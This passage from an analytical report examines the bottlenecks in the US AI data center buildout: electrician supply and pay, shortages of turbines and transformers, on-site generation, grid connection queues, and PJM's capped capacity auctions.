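| Data centers, electricians (CSIS) | 0.9 | 18,000 | 2% of electricians |
| Data centers, electricians (if they do half the work) | 2.5 | 50,000 | 6% of electricians |
| Power plants, all trades | 6 | 120,000 | 1.5% of construction workers |

The shares assume about 8 million construction workers and 821,000 electricians, the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for electrician jobs in 2025. Some of the power plant workers are also electricians, so AI's full share of electricians is higher than the table shows.

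CSIS is more pessimistic. It estimates that by 2030 the AI buildout will need between 63,000 and 140,000 skilled workers beyond the normal growth of the trades, and it concludes that existing workers changing jobs cannot fill that need. But even 140,000 is less than 2% of all construction workers, and 190,000 construction workers quit their jobs in September 2026 alone (Phillips, 2026, *Nearly 200K construction workers quit in September*). A roofer who quits can't simply take an electrician's job, but the number of quits suggests that builders who offer better pay can find people willing to move.

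### What electricians earn

The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $108,510. SkillUp's *Electrician Salary* (2026) gives the official median for the year before as $62,350, so median pay rose only 1.3%. Over the same year, it rose by about 3% in the construction trades and across all occupations. If electricians had become scarce everywhere, their pay should have risen faster than other workers' pay.

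However, the official figures could miss much of the change. They predate the 2026 surge in spending. The underlying survey excludes overtime and combines answers from three years, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). New apprentices also earn less than experienced workers, so hiring many of them can hold down the median even while each electrician's pay rises.

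Construction jobs at data centers pay up to 30% more than typical ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. The gap is wider in Abilene. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm there, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he had lost five workers to the data centers. He can afford to pay $20 an hour, and they pay $35, plus overtime and a daily allowance.

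Long hours widen the gap. With time and a half after 40 hours, an electrician who works a 60-hour week at $35 an hour earns $2,450. That is about three times the $800 that Wristen pays for 40 hours, and about twice as much per hour worked.

Wristen's rate is well below the national median of $30.38 an hour, while the data centers' basic rate is only 15% above that median. Abilene therefore shows how much a huge project can raise pay in a low-wage city. The premium is probably smaller where electricians already earn more.

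### Where extra workers come from

A contractor who needs more labor within weeks can offer overtime. Going from 40 to 60 hours a week adds 50% to the hours worked and, with time and a half, 17% to the average hourly wage. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the boom has brought union members plenty of work and overtime. But contractors can't repeat this gain once crews are already working long weeks, and tired workers get less done in an hour.

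Contractors can also bring in workers from farther away. Some of Microsoft's electricians commute as far as 75 miles or move temporarily. Quartz (2026) reports that 60% of data center construction workers come from outside the local area. A daily allowance helps these workers pay for lodging.

Over several months, workers can move from other kinds of construction. The chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, said data centers have kept contractors busy while other parts of the market weakened (quoted in Obando, 2026, *Construction backlog rebounded in August as more firms won data centers*). The *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), from the annual survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, shows the same unevenness. It reports that 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% in the past year, while 34% had expanded theirs by at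 least 5%. Among firms with more than $500 million in revenue, 79% had expanded.

State licensing slows some of these moves, because most states require electricians to pass a test. Texas has loosened its rules through a reciprocity agreement with Alabama, Arkansas and Iowa that lets experienced electricians from those states start work sooner, according to The Texas Tribune.

Economists do not seem to have published a supply elasticity for electricians, but the housing boom of the 2000s suggests how fast the trade can grow. Official survey data in FRED's *Employed full time* series show that the number of full-time electricians rose 16%, from 668,000 in 2004 to 778,000 in 2006. Nearly two-thirds of that increase only made up for jobs lost since 2000, so many of the recruits may have been former electricians returning to the trade, and there may be fewer of them to hire now. Even so, growth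 at half that rate would add more than 60,000 electricians in two years today, more than building 20 gigawatts of data centers a year would employ.

Data center builders can get more electricians even if the trade does not grow, as long as they can hire from other employers. Suppose nobody new becomes an electrician, and other employers cut their electrician workforce by 0.5% for each 1% rise in pay. If data centers employ 6% of all electricians, the earlier formula for AI's share of use gives a supply elasticity of about 8 for data center builders. A 10% rise in pay across the trade would then increase the number of electricians working on data centers by roughly three-quarters.

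The 0.5 is an assumption, and it is least reliable over short periods, because homes and families make it hard for workers to move quickly. The formula also describes the whole country. In a small city with one very large site, AI's share of the local workforce is much larger and the local elasticity is much lower, so developers there depend on workers who travel.

### Training and immigration

Most electricians learn their trade in an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. Someone who starts in 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031. Apprentices work on real projects while they train, so they add some labor much sooner, but experienced electricians have to spend time supervising them.

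The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900 between 2025 and 2035, or about 7,600 a year. If construction doubled from 20 to 40 gigawatts a year, data centers would need another 18,000 to 50,000 electricians, or two to seven years of that growth. Unless training expands, most of them would have to come from other work.

CSIS thinks the main obstacle to more training is a shortage of instructors. An electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field but often only $50,000 to $70,000 as a teacher. AI companies could easily pay the difference. Adding $50,000 to the salaries of a thousand instructors would cost $50 million a year, less than half of the $115 million that Meta is putting into training construction workers, according to Engineering News-Record's *Meta Makes $115M Bet on Construction Labor Pipeline for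 AI Data Centers*. There is also no obvious shortage of people who want to be trained. Quartz reports that one program for fiber installers drew 35,000 applications in its first week.

The risk of a bust may discourage some people from starting a long apprenticeship. When the housing boom ended, the number of full-time electricians fell 6%, from 777,000 in 2007 to 728,000 in 2008.

Immigration law affects the supply of workers from abroad more than pay does. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration's immigration crackdown has largely cut off a traditional source of construction workers. In AGC's survey, 71% of firms reported no effect from immigration enforcement over the previous six months, but 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers. AGC (2026) is asking for more temporary work visas for construction, and CSIS wants faster licensing for tradespeople who trained in other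 countries. Congress could quickly allow more foreign workers in, but until it does, higher wages will not bring many more.

Builders can also use less labor on site by ordering factory-built modules, such as sections of a computer hall with the wiring and cooling already installed. Deloitte notes that this moves work away from places that lack enough workers in particular trades.

### Tripling pay at one site

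If each of the 5,000 workers at Abilene costs $150,000 a year, tripling their pay would add $1.5 billion a year to the developer's costs. At early-2026 rents, a 1.2-gigawatt site brings in $12 billion to $15.6 billion a year, so the raise would equal five to six and a half weeks of rent each year. If each worker costs $200,000, as in the earlier estimate with overtime and overheads, the raise would equal seven to nine weeks of rent.

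The site has 5,000 workers only at its peak. At 6,000 person-years for the whole project and $150,000 per person-year, tripling pay adds $1.8 billion, about 6% of Abilene's $32 billion cost. To recover that in rent, the developer has to open the site six to eight weeks sooner, or a little over three months sooner using the Carnegie Endowment model's lower estimate of the cost of delay.

The raise may not save that much time. If it attracts 10% more workers and the job speeds up in proportion, a two-year project finishes about two months early. Saving two months justifies the raise if the owner would otherwise lose all the rent, but not under the Carnegie estimate. Most of the extra money goes to workers who were already there, so tripling everyone's pay is an expensive way to get a slightly larger crew.

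A developer can spend much less by raising pay only for the scarcest workers. If electricians do 18% of the work, as CSIS assumes, tripling only their pay adds about $320 million, or less than a week and a half of rent. Other trades would probably ask for raises too, but the developer could give them smaller ones and still save most of the $1.8 billion.

### The delays that contractors report

AGC's survey is the main evidence that money has not solved the problem. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, down from 45% in 2025, and were the most common cause of delay. Late or scarce electrical equipment came next, at 29%. Among firms with openings for electricians, 81% had trouble filling them. The most common difficulty contractors reported with data center projects was the availability of workers or subcontractors.

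Yet a firm that struggles to fill a job might be able to fill it by offering higher pay. Wristen is short of electricians partly because data centers have outbid him, so his answer to such a survey would be little evidence of whether data centers can find workers. Only 28% of the firms had worked on a data center in the past year. The results also show how many firms had delays, but not how long the delays lasted. AGC campaigns for training funds and work visas, so it has some reason to emphasize shortages.

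The labor market has nevertheless tightened since the last official wage figures. Phillips reports that contractors had 298,000 open jobs at the end of September 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. In AGC's survey, 55% of firms had raised hourly workers' base pay by more than they had the year before. These are early signs of a price premium, but a premium does not rule out delays.

The best-known shortage figures are less informative about data centers. ITIF reports a shortage of roughly 439,000 construction workers in November 2025, and Quartz cites an estimate that the industry needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026. Both figures cover all construction, including homes and roads. Quartz also describes an official projection of about 81,000 electrician openings a year as a shortage, but many of these openings come from workers retiring or changing occupations, and employers fill them through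 ordinary hiring. The latest projection is 72,700 openings a year.

Goldman Sachs estimates that the United States will need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). That total covers far more than AI, but it includes 207,000 specialized jobs on power lines and local networks that require three to four years of training. Utilities may therefore run short of line workers even where data center developers can find enough electricians.

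Contractors find experienced workers harder to hire than inexperienced ones. In AGC's survey, half the firms said candidates lacked essential skills or the right license. Among those with openings for superintendents, who run the work on site, 75% had trouble filling them. CSIS notes that AI racks draw so much power that electricians often need extra training even after an apprenticeship. A mistake can damage equipment worth millions of dollars, so a developer would be unwise to leave the final connections to beginners.

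Late design changes make the labor shortage worse. ThinkSet, a consulting firm's magazine, reports that owners often alter a data center during construction to suit newer GPUs or a different cooling system, which adds work when the crew has the least time to spare. In the tightest markets, such as Northern Virginia, Texas and Arizona, contractors may refuse to bid unless the owner agrees to cover large increases in labor and material costs. Owners who agree can still get their sites built, at a higher price. But if an owner learns a few months before opening that the site needs more experienced electricians, and none are available nearby, the shortage is a hard limit on that site until another project releases its crew.

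## Transformers, turbines and on-site power

Electricians cannot finish a data center if the transformers or generators have not arrived. Builders can generate electricity in many ways, so a shortage of generators mostly raises the price of power. They have far fewer ways to do without high-voltage equipment, and a shortage of transformers can delay a site for years.

### What the equipment does and why it takes so long to make

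Long-distance power lines run at 100,000 volts or more because less energy is lost at high voltage. At the edge of a large site, a few house-sized transformers lower the voltage to between 13,000 and 35,000 volts. Smaller transformers beside the computer halls lower it again to a few hundred volts. A one-gigawatt site needs at least 400 of these smaller transformers if each handles 2.5 megawatts. Circuit breakers and switchgear connect the stages.

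A large transformer consists of copper coils around a core of thin steel sheets, in a tank of oil. The core needs a special electrical steel that only one company makes in the United States. Engineers design most large units for a particular place on the grid. Workers wind the coils largely by hand and take years to train, so expanding a factory does not by itself produce more transformers. A unit that fails its final tests may need months of repairs.

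A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive a generator. In the most efficient machines the exhaust is hotter than the blades' melting point, so makers cast the blades from nickel alloys with tiny air channels inside to cool them. Few foundries can do this, and they also supply jet engine makers. Fortune quotes power consultant Mark Nelson as saying that "only a few companies on Earth" can make the most efficient turbines. Patel of SemiAnalysis counts three companies that make turbines for combined-cycle plants: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. These plants use the exhaust heat to run a second turbine on steam.

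### Prices and order books

GE Vernova had 55 gigawatts of gas turbines on order or reserved in mid-2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). A year later it had 116 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it signed 20 gigawatts of new business and shipped 3. Siemens Energy has 69 gigawatts on its order books and Mitsubishi has 35 for large turbines (Jaffe, 2026), for a total of 220 across the three companies. SemiAnalysis has estimated that the three could together make about 60 gigawatts a year, and even at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog.

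The average price per kilowatt of GE Vernova's turbine orders will be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Data center operators make up a fifth of the company's roughly 100 gas customers, but some of the others are power companies buying turbines to supply data centers.

Demand may have started to respond to the price. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reports that turbine orders slowed in the third quarter. According to ServerNews, GE Vernova signed 52 gigawatts in the first nine months of the year. It signed 20 in the second quarter and apparently about as many in the first, which leaves only 10 to 12 for the third. That is still two to four times its recent quarterly shipments, and one slow quarter may not mean much.

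Transformer prices have risen much less. They have increased 29% since December 2021, while consumer prices have risen by about a sixth, so the real increase is only about 10%. But the wait for a large transformer in the United States grew from about a year in 2021 to more than two years in 2024. Transformer makers seem to have rationed supply mainly by making buyers wait, whereas turbine makers have done so partly by raising prices. A developer who can afford a transformer may therefore still be unable to get one quickly.

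Order books for grid equipment have grown as fast as those for turbines. GE Vernova's grew from $9 billion at the end of 2022 (Briefs) to $42.2 billion in September 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). Part of the increase presumably came from its buyout of the transformer maker Prolec in early 2026. The Information reports that transformers were so hard to get in September 2025 that an OpenAI manager had almost considered assembling them in-house.

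### Why makers expand slowly

GE Vernova plans to raise turbine production at its factories in France and South Carolina to 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. The company expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, enough to keep the expanded factories busy for more than five years. Prolec is spending about $300 million on plants in the United States and Mexico. Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025) reports that this spending will peak in 2026 and support sales in 2028. Hitachi Energy's transformer plant in Virginia is also due to open in 2028.

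Turbine makers have had too many factories before. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the industry could build about 400 large turbines a year but would sell only about 110. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts that November, and General Electric announced 12,000 in its power business a month later. Managers who lived through that have good reason to doubt that orders from an AI boom will still be coming in ten years.

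GE Vernova's use of its cash fits this caution. In October 2026 it doubled its share buyback authorization to $20 billion and agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, a maker of high-voltage equipment. Buybacks add no manufacturing capacity, and the Trench deal, like the $5.3 billion buyout of Prolec, adds none unless GE Vernova expands the factories it acquires. The company is expanding its turbine factories, but the slower third quarter suggests that building many more could have been a mistake.

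High prices have drawn in other suppliers. Sonal Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) reports that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market and that Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are also expanding. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American turbine orders, according to ServerNews.

### What a place in the queue is worth

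Under a slot reservation agreement, a customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule and makes the firm order later. GE Vernova's customers converted 10 gigawatts of reservations into orders in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). The company told investors in 2025 that it was pricing new reservations above its existing orders, so later customers pay more and wait longer.

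Deposits are small compared with what a data center earns. If a power plant costs $1,500 per kilowatt, a deposit of 10% to 15% on a gigawatt is $150 million to $225 million. At early-2026 rents, the data center would earn that in four to eight days. A developer can therefore reserve more generators than it is likely to need, or reserve from several makers at once, and some of the 220 gigawatts probably consists of these extra reservations. Customers will take less equipment than the order books show, but a developer at the back of the queue still has to wait until the extra orders are canceled.

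Some early buyers of turbines are now selling their places in the queue. Patel says that people who foresaw the shortage bought up capacity from the three large makers between 2023 and 2025 and can now charge extra to deploy it. Other kinds of generator limit how much they can charge. If a developer can get another kind for $3,500 per kilowatt, an early place in the queue for a turbine plant that costs $1,500 per kilowatt is worth at most about $2,000 per kilowatt, plus whatever the turbine plant saves in fuel by being more efficient.

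### Ways around a late transformer

Repair shops can rewind an old transformer in less time than a factory takes to build a new one. But the buyer has to find a unit with suitable voltages and capacity, and owners rarely retire large transformers that still work. Refurbishment therefore can't supply an industry that is doubling its capacity every year or two, though it can help an individual site.

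Standard designs help more if a company builds many sites. When the company orders identical transformers, the manufacturer skips most of the engineering, and the company can send each finished unit to whichever site is ready for it. A utility may still insist on its own specification where the site connects to the grid.

The United States already imports about four-fifths of its large transformers. Factories abroad also have queues, though Chinese makers have had more spare capacity. Buying from them carries two extra risks. The first is that the equipment may need rebuilding, which can use up the time the buyer hoped to save. The Information mentions a Chinese power transformer that had to be rebuilt for an American data center. The second is that the US government could restrict Chinese equipment before an order is delivered. It did so on parts of the high-voltage grid in 2020, for security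 reasons, and dropped the restriction the following year.

Developers can also get more transformer bids by designing for a voltage that many factories serve. A site with its own engines or small turbines generates power at around 13,000 volts, which the data halls' own transformers can take directly. Up to a few hundred megawatts, such a site may need no large transformer until it connects to the grid, though it still needs hundreds of small ones and a lot of switchgear.

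New designs could eventually replace some of these small units. GE Vernova has an order from a large cloud company for a 6-megawatt solid-state transformer, which changes voltage mainly with electronic switches. Patel expects factories in Asia to ship blocks of about two megawatts that convert high-voltage power into the direct current the racks use. The GE Vernova order is too small to ease the 2026 shortage much.

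Data center builders can also outbid other transformer buyers. Prolec told investors that data centers made up 10% of its sales in 2024 and would make up 20% in 2025. With the illustrative values used earlier, that one-year increase cuts the supply elasticity that AI companies face from 7.5 to 3.5, which is still comfortable. But data center builders mostly outbid utilities, which need transformers to connect data centers to the grid, so a developer that takes a unit from the local utility may delay its own connection.

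### Other ways to generate power

Developers who cannot wait until 2031 for a large turbine have several alternatives. The table's efficiencies and unit sizes are typical engineering values. Patel gives the $1,500 figure and the $3,500 ceiling. The solar figure is a rough calculation, explained below.

| Option | Size of one unit | Share of fuel energy turned into power | Cost per kilowatt | Main drawback |
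|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 400 MW or more | about 60% | $1,500 | Three makers, long queue |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | about 40% | up to $3,500 | Needs the same blade foundries as jet engines |
| Piston or ship engine | 2–20 MW | 40–50% | up to $3,500 | Exhaust and frequent maintenance |
| Fuel cell | under 1 MW | 50–60% | up to $3,500 | Price |
| Solar with batteries | any | – | about $7,000 | Land and cloudy weather |

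Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines that turn a generator instead of pushing a plane. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of roughly 2 to 3 gigawatts. Boom Supersonic, which set out to build a supersonic airliner, is working with the developer Crusoe to enter the same market.

Patel counts about ten companies that make suitable piston engines, and manufacturers that used to depend on trucks and cars have spare capacity they could convert. Ship engines power the New Jersey data center that DataOne is building for Nebius. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. Patel rates the main American maker, Bloom Energy, highly because it can add production quickly and earn back the cost of doing so.

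Most of these machines burn more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, a turbine that is 40% efficient costs about $100 more per kilowatt in fuel each year than a plant that is 60% efficient. For a one-gigawatt data center, the extra fuel is little more than 1% of yearly costs. Patel advises developers who can't get an efficient turbine to accept an inefficient one.

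Solar power needs no gas, but in a sunny place, one kilowatt of steady power takes about four kilowatts of panels and 16 hours of battery storage. At $1,000 per kilowatt for the panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, this costs about $7,000. After subtracting the fuel saved, compute would cost around 8% more than if it ran on power from an efficient gas plant. That is affordable, but a few cloudy days would empty the batteries, so the site would also need gas generators or a grid connection. A gigawatt of steady solar power also takes tens of square miles of land.

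### The case that power will keep up

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, restates the argument Ho and colleagues made in Epoch AI's newsletter in December 2025 that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power, which costs much less. They can get it quickly from gas turbines, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Solar power can add more. The existing grid would also have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours, and made those cuts when the grid is under most strain. Ostrovsky expects American AI data centers to need about 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

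Ostrovsky also points out that American electricity generation has stayed flat for decades because demand was flat, and that prices hardly moved. This removes one reason for pessimism, but it is weak evidence that supply will respond quickly now. The industry hasn't needed to grow for twenty years, so it has had little reason to keep the factories and crews that growth requires.

xAI moved quickly by renting existing mobile generators, so its speed is not a good guide to the whole industry. A rental fleet can power the first few sites within months, but after that developers have to wait for factories to build more generators.

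Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fueled generating equipment and counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centers. He expects turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar power to supply tens of gigawatts each, and about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to use on-site power. The orders show that buyers want the equipment and that manufacturers are willing to promise it, but deliveries will fall short of orders if many buyers have reserved more than they need.

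A rough calculation suggests that Patel's forecast is reasonable at the current pace of building. He adds 20% to 30% to IT capacity for cooling and losses, assumes turbines run at about 90% of their rating, and cites the grid operator PJM's planned spare capacity of roughly 20%. On those assumptions, 20 gigawatts of IT capacity need 32 to 35 gigawatts of generators. If half of those generators are at data centers, manufacturers have to deliver 16 to 18 gigawatts a year to those sites. GE Vernova's orders for aircraft-derived turbines alone are running at about 10 gigawatts a year.

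### Objections

SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, expects the American grid's spare generating capacity, after allowing for peak demand and reserves, to approach zero and turn negative by 2027. This is compatible with his optimism because he expects developers to build their own generation when the grid runs out. The IFP, a think tank, likewise calls on-site generation the most viable way to power five-gigawatt sites within five years. But much of the additional power would then have to come from on-site equipment, and the grid could cover little of the shortfall if that equipment arrived late.

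The 16 manufacturers' machines also share several constraints. Nearly all of them run on natural gas, so choosing between turbines and fuel cells doesn't help a site without a pipeline, as Oracle found in New Mexico. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that powering the data centers will require a 10% to 20% increase in American gas production, and that new export terminals will require about as much again. It describes this as technically feasible, with mainly institutional and regulatory obstacles. Most of the machines also need air permits, and those with turbine blades depend on the same supply of castings.

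Running a site without the grid costs more because it needs spare generators in case one fails. A site that runs on two 50-megawatt turbines needs a third, which is 50% more capacity than it uses. With ten 10-megawatt engines, it may need only one or two spares. This partly makes up for the lower efficiency of small machines, but the developer still has to buy the spares and maintain every machine.

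Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* lists transmission lines, transformers and turbines as badly undersupplied and unlikely to recover fully within a few years. This is true of turbines, but their shortage matters less than it seems because developers can switch to other generating equipment. Much of the rationing already happens through price, and even the expensive alternatives add only a few percent to the cost of compute. For developers who have access to gas and order a year or two ahead, the turbine shortage raises costs but doesn't prevent them from building.

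Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that debates about gas, nuclear and solar distract from the harder problem of delivering power where people need it. The equipment market supports this, because a buyer who can't get a large transformer can look for another supplier, an old unit or a different voltage, but no other kind of machine does the same job at that scale. The shortage is a hard limit for two years or more at a grid-connected site whose owner has not ordered a transformer. It is closer to a price premium for the industry as a whole, since AI companies can still take transformers from other buyers and new factories should start to ease the shortage around 2028.

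On-site generation only partly eases this shortage. The Abilene site started on gas generators while Texas's grid operator could supply only eight of the site's buildings, but the manager who thought of assembling transformers was trying to equip that site too.

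## Grid connections, permits and local consent

A developer who has bought transformers and turbines still needs the utility to agree to connect the site, a regulator to approve its emissions, and the city or county to allow the building. None of them sells its approval at a market price, so a company that can outbid everyone for equipment may still have to wait or build elsewhere.

### How a data center gets a grid connection

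Power plants and large electricity users usually apply through separate queues, but the steps are much the same. For a data center they are:

1. **Request.** The developer tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when. Many utilities also want a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land.
2. **Study.** Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If a line or transformer would overload, the grid needs an upgrade.
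3. **Cost estimate.** The utility prices the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. A more detailed study of the physical connection then produces a second estimate and a second chance to withdraw.
4. **Agreement.** The two sides sign a contract that sets the amount of power, the date and who pays.
5. **Upgrades.** The utility orders the equipment and builds. The site usually gets its full power only when this work is finished.

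Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that power plants that signed connection agreements in 2023 had typically waited 34 months from request to agreement. The typical wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. These figures cover power plants, and data centers may wait for less time or more. The last step, building a new transmission line, can be the slowest. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes four to eight years in a rich country, compared with one to two years for building a very large data center.

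Engineers sometimes have to repeat a grid connection study because it assumes that upgrades for earlier applicants will be in place. If one of those applicants withdraws, the results for everyone behind it may be wrong. One wind farm's bill for grid upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Many grid operators now study power plants in groups, so that a single withdrawal has less effect.

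### Why a richer buyer can't move up

American regulators chose first-come, first-served queues for power plants in the early 2000s, when the grid had spare capacity and they worried that utilities would favor their own plants. Requests cost almost nothing. A place near the front can now be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers apply before they have customers, and some apply in several places for a single project. This lengthens the queue, which gives developers more reason to apply early. In October 2025, data centers with a total demand of 143.5 gigawatts were asking to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Works in Progress reports that applicants eventually withdrew 72% of all requests made since 2000.

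Regulators set a utility's charges and require it to treat similar customers alike, so it can't take a payment to serve one of them first. Some developers offer to pay for all the upgrades their sites need. This settles who bears the cost and may win over a reluctant regulator, but the upgrades take just as long to build.

Grid operators are trying to remove weak projects from the connection queue. PJM, the largest American grid operator, now studies power plants on a "first-ready, first-served" basis and expects this to take one to two years. In November 2026 it proposed to FERC, the federal energy regulator, a single one-year review for power plants and large users together (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A 2025 Texas law charges large users at least $100,000 for an initial study and makes them disclose duplicate requests.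 These requirements are enough to deter some speculators, but a company with a $35 billion project still can't pay to move ahead in the queue.

### PJM's capped auctions

A data center with a connection also needs enough power plants on the grid to supply it on the hottest and coldest days. PJM arranges this through capacity auctions, in which power plant owners promise to supply power if needed, and some customers promise to cut their use, during a year that starts two or three years later. PJM pays them per megawatt per day, whether or not it needs them, and recovers the money from the companies that sell electricity to consumers. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

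| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $29 | $2.2 billion | none |
| 2025–26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | none |
| 2026–27 | $329 (cap) | $16.1 billion | none |
| 2027–28 | $333 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 6.5 gigawatts |
| 2028–29 | $325 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 6.8 gigawatts |

The jump to $14.7 billion had several causes. Forecasts of data center demand rose sharply just after plants with 54 gigawatts of capacity had closed between 2011 and 2023. PJM also began rating plants more strictly, which cut the supply it could count by about 2.6 gigawatts. With almost no spare supply, small changes moved the price a lot. PJM then agreed with the governors of its 13 states on a price cap and floor, and all three auctions since have ended at the cap.

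The shortfalls in the last two auctions were the first region-wide shortfalls in PJM's history. For 2028–29, PJM has 14.7% more capacity than its expected peak demand, compared with a target of 20%. PJM (2026) says this raises the risk of outages but does not make them certain. Its next auction is due in December 2026.

A price cap can cause a shortfall because it stops the price from rising far enough to attract more supply or make buyers use less. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy, who concluded that "the current system doesn't work to bring online new capacity."

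However, the cap directly caused very little of the latest shortfall. When PJM reran the July auction without the cap, using the same bids, the price rose to $555 and the total cost by $13.3 billion, but this brought in only 77 more megawatts, about 1% of what was missing. In the previous auction, the cap excluded 810 megawatts, an eighth of the shortfall. Sellers might have bid differently in July without a cap, but that auction took place only 23 months before the supply year, too late for new gas turbines at any price.

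The cap could do more harm if it lasts. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) notes that it can discourage investment and encourage owners to sell their capacity to neighboring regions. Power plant capacity would be short in 2028 at any price, but the cap may be one of the reasons for a shortage in the early 2030s.

AI companies could easily pay the uncapped price. A gigawatt of demand costs about $119 million a year at the cap and would cost $202 million at the uncapped price of $555. The difference is 1% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site. But everyone else would pay the higher price too, and the governors wanted to protect households from higher bills. A data center owner who wants to pay more has to do so outside the auction. In June 2026 PJM began matching large customers with developers of new power plants, for contracts that often last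 ten years or more.

Analysts disagree about why supply has been slow to respond. PJM mainly blames equipment shortages and local permits. It says that projects totaling 57 gigawatts have finished its studies and have received or signed a connection agreement, and that many are held up for reasons unrelated to PJM. Projects totaling another 24 gigawatts have canceled signed agreements since 2020. Works in Progress blames the queue, and calculates that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

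PJM has an interest in blaming others, but the queue can't be what is keeping projects that have already left it from being built. The old queue probably did reduce supply for 2027, because plants due by then had to apply between 2015 and 2021. For later years, turbines and permits matter more than the queue.

Speculative data centers may have inflated the measured shortage as well as the queue. PJM initially planned an emergency purchase of 6.8 gigawatts to cover the shortage. It postponed the purchase in September after FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of a dispute over who should pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. By November, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 0.63 gigawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces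 utility risks*). Some of the drop in forecast demand could, however, come from real projects that gave up on getting power.

### Agreeing to be cut off at peak times

Much of the grid's capacity is used only during a few hours of very high demand. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that planners wrongly assume every large user will draw its full power in those hours, and so require upgrades that would be unnecessary for a site that can cut its use then. It proposes giving data centers faster or larger connections if they sign an enforceable promise to make those cuts. Its author advises Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose.

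AI companies would lose far less money by accepting occasional power cuts than by waiting longer for a connection. The estimate in Epoch AI's work that the grid has room for another 76 gigawatts assumes cuts equal to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. At early-2026 rents, losing those hours would cost a one-gigawatt site $25 million to $33 million. A month's delay costs about $450 million even in the Carnegie Endowment model. Batteries or gas generators at the site could keep some of the chips running through the cuts.

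Wu and colleagues simulated three data centers on a standard test network for a year. With no flexibility, the network could host 4.6 gigawatts of data centers. Letting them postpone some jobs and send others to a different site raised that to 6.2 gigawatts, or 34% more, without new lines. Most of the gain came from postponing work. The gain may not be 34% in practice, because a real grid has different weak points and a company that rents every chip around the clock may have less work it can postpone.

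In practice, flexibility has achieved much less so far. CSIS says planners won't grant service based on promises they can't verify. The trials it describes include one at a 70-megawatt test site. Google agreed in August 2025 to reduce some AI work when two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, are short of power. PJM tried to go further by imposing cuts on large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

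The Texas grid has the best record with interruptible connections, though for power plants rather than data centers. It connects plants before all the upgrades are finished and reduces their output when lines are full, which is a large part of why its queue moves faster than any other. Other American grids offer a similar choice, but applicants for 87% of the capacity prefer to wait for a full connection, because an interruptible plant can't earn capacity payments. A data center loses no such payments, so it has more reason to accept an interruptible connection.

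### Moratoria and air permits

Zoning rules determine what an owner may build on a piece of land. Where they allow data centers "by right", a developer needs only routine permits. Elsewhere, local officials decide on each project and can refuse it. A moratorium stops all applications, usually for a few months or a year while officials write new rules.

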